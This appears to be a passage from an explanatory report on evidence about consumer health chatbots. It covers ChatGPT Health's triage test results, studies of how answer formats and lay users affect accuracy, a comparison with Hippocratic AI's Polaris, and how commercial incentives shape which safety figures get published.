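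OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If each asked one question and 1% of the answers were unsafe, that would be 3 million unsafe answers a week. The 1% isn't an estimate of ChatGPT's failure rate, because the 99% figure came from different users doing different work, and many of the 300 million use other models. Many unsafe answers also do no harm, since people ignore them or see a doctor anyway. But at this scale even a low failure rate can affect many people. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), most health conversations in the US take place outside 8am to 5pm, when it is harder to reach a doctor who could correct a mistake.

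Real records are also messier than most tests. HealthRex built *SimEHR*, a simulated record system for testing agents, in response to the complaint that medical benchmarks give a model the relevant facts already gathered and formatted. In a real chart, a model has to find the right tab, read scanned reports and notice an abnormal result that nobody flagged. OpenAI's inbox tasks are more realistic than exam questions because the model had to find its way around a chart, but they can't measure what happens when a hurried clinician is approving dozens of drafts a day.

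### A triage test two days after launch

ChatGPT Health received an outside test almost immediately. Between 9 and 11 January, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, asked it how urgently patients needed care. The team, mostly from Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each one in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's opinion. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency using clinical guidelines. Half of the 960 responses concerned cases with a single correct level:

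| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

News coverage concentrated on the last row, in which ChatGPT Health said the patient could wait a day or two in 52% of its responses to emergencies. But those 64 responses came from four descriptions of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, the service made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two tests gives an error rate of 17%, though this figure also depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

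The narrower result is still alarming, because ChatGPT Health recommended waiting in 28 of 32 responses about the asthma attack. In one explanation, it identified carbon dioxide building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

Connecting the user's own data, OpenAI's main selling point, had mixed effects. When the descriptions included test results and vital signs, the share of patients sent to a doctor unnecessarily fell from 95% to 34%. The share of emergencies missed rose slightly, from 47% to 56%, although with so few cases this could be chance.

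The test also found a problem with a safeguard that applies to everyone, a banner offering a suicide helpline. When a 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether someone needs a helpline, it appeared in none. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 suicide-related descriptions.

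### Does the answer format explain the result?

An OpenAI spokesperson objected that ChatGPT Health is for conversations with follow-up questions, not a single prompt, according to Digital Health Insights. The researchers acknowledged this but pointed out that their descriptions were clearer than most patients would write. Their prompt required ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters and forbade it to ask for more information.

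Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the answer format mattered. They first wrote an asthma case and gave it to each of five general models 25 times per format. GPT-5.2 correctly recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of the letter-choice runs and all of the free-answer runs. Two Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

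This seemed to support OpenAI, but a second experiment had the opposite result. The team gave the original 60 descriptions to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency descriptions, the models missed the emergency 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time when they answered a patient-style message freely. All of the free-text errors were advice to get care the same day, which the graders classed as "within 24–48 hours". Many of the free-text answers also told the patient to go to hospital if another sign appeared.

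Whether that counts as a failure depends on the patient. Someone who reads "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your breathing gets worse" may be fine, or may wait until the evening and deteriorate. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. Their work is a good reason to doubt that 52% is a general failure rate, but it doesn't show that the service was safe.

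Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a version that used a small model, gpt-5-mini. By July, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. In September, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model. The January result therefore doesn't show how today's ChatGPT would handle the same asthma attack.

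Newer models also don't reliably warn users when they are wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 cases in which a chatbot underestimated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbot rated its confidence as high in all 23.

Specialised triage tools make mistakes too. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's health advice line. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to hospital. The NHS tool suggested a call with a nurse for one of them, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. It did better on the milder cases, where both chatbots overestimated the urgency of a kidney infection. Five emergencies are too few to rank the products, but they show that a tool made for triage does not always give a safer answer than a general-purpose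 chatbot.

### When ordinary people do the asking

In all these triage tests, researchers wrote the patient's message. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford in which participants received a medical scenario and consulted a chatbot about it themselves. They identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% chose the right next step, such as going to the emergency room or staying at home. These results are taken from *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR.

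Bean told Riddle that people don't know what they are supposed to tell the model. Two participants described the same life-threatening condition. One mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot recommended going to the emergency room. The other left out that phrase, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying home. A doctor would have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it had started.

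OpenAI replied that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the problems. This may well be true, since a model that asks better questions would help in this situation. But higher scores on written cases wouldn't prove it, because the trial measured what a person and a chatbot achieve together. OpenAI would have to repeat the trial with a current model to show that the results had improved.

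Some doctors think chatbots should be compared with the care available to patients. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use chatbots because care is often expensive or hard to get, and he considers their advice much better than nothing. Adam Rodman advises against using them to decide whether something is an emergency, but sees great value in using them before or after an appointment. Both could be right, since a chatbot can help most of its users and still lead a few to stay at home when they shouldn't.

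The best result for OpenAI's technology in patient care is still the Penda Health study in Kenya, in which clinicians made fewer errors with an AI assistant during routine primary care. OpenAI's January announcement cites the study as early evidence that AI can improve care with safeguards and clinicians' oversight, though the announcement doesn't name the model. The Oxford participants lacked that oversight, which matters because a clinician who gets a bad suggestion can examine the patient.

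### ChatGPT's health service and Polaris compared

Hippocratic AI's Polaris is a useful comparison for Health in ChatGPT, because both talk directly to patients.

| Step | Health in ChatGPT | Polaris |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Understanding records, results and everyday health, but not diagnosis or treatment | Phoning patients about routine, non-diagnostic matters |
| Testing | HealthBench, plus physicians' tests without published figures | 306,965 practice interactions with 6,527 clinicians, and a severity grade for each error |
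| Limits | US adults only, but no bar on urgent questions | Low-risk tasks, with a transfer to a person when needed |
| Monitoring | Feedback from early users, and OpenAI's wider tracking of mental health conversations | Automated scoring of every call, plus staff review of transcripts and incidents |
| Outside review | Mount Sinai's test, without OpenAI's involvement | Independent physicians, who saw the complex cases the company passed on |

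Both companies say their products do not diagnose, but Hippocratic has more control over what a conversation covers. It places the call, so it knows that it is checking on a heart patient after a hospital stay and can list the questions likely to come up. ChatGPT users choose the subject themselves, and Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that people will bring emergencies to such a service whatever its maker intended.

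OpenAI and Hippocratic differed more in what they measured than in how much effort they put into testing. OpenAI's physicians gave feedback more often than Hippocratic's clinicians made practice calls. But OpenAI used that feedback to improve and evaluate its models across 30 areas of health, while Hippocratic used the calls to calculate how often one product gave harmful advice. Only Hippocratic's method produces a rate that buyers can compare with the maximum they would accept.

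Outsiders could review ChatGPT more easily than Hippocratic's products. Because OpenAI sells to the public, researchers could sign up, find failures and publish them without asking the company. Hippocratic sells to health systems, so a researcher would normally need help from the company or one of its customers. UpDoc's insulin software had stronger outside review than either, since the FDA examined it before sale.

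### Which buyers get the evidence

OpenAI's launches fit the idea that commercial pressure now rewards evidence for particular fields, at least in hospitals. A hospital can ask for figures and run its own checks before it signs a contract. The head of UCSF Health, a pilot partner for the link to patient records, said in OpenAI's September announcement that clinicians there were helping to validate the new features. Consumers with free accounts lack that bargaining power, and the service appeals to them because it already has their records. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) described the January launch as a bid to become a hub for personal health data.

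The published safety rates cover the products where they are least needed, because a doctor who gets a bad answer has some chance of noticing.

Sales can't explain everything, though, because OpenAI published its highest safety figure for ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free. The company may hope that doctors who like the free version will persuade their hospitals to buy the paid one. A product for doctors may also be easier to test, because doctors can try it at work and judge the answers themselves. Testing the consumer service properly would mean recruiting members of the public and following what they did with the advice, as the Oxford team did in its simulation.

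Building for one field also seems to improve the product. On OpenAI's own benchmark of clinical tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without it, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership. The article notes that a company has a conflict of interest when it tests its own models on a benchmark it built. Even so, a nearly 11-point gain from the same underlying model gives OpenAI a reason to keep making versions for particular professions.

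This change is less evident in law. Law firms can also demand evidence, but the score that accompanied Anthropic's expansion came from a benchmark that lets an answer's good points offset an invented case. Fortune's report included nothing like the physicians' safety ratings alongside the score. Lawyers remain responsible for what they file, which may make it easier for a lab to sell them a tool without a published error rate.

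Hospitals' demands could eventually help consumers, since OpenAI uses closely related models for both and can apply what it learns from doctors to its answers for patients. But the safety rates for the hospital product don't apply to the consumer version. OpenAI says physicians extensively tested the consumer version before July, so it probably has comparable figures it could publish.
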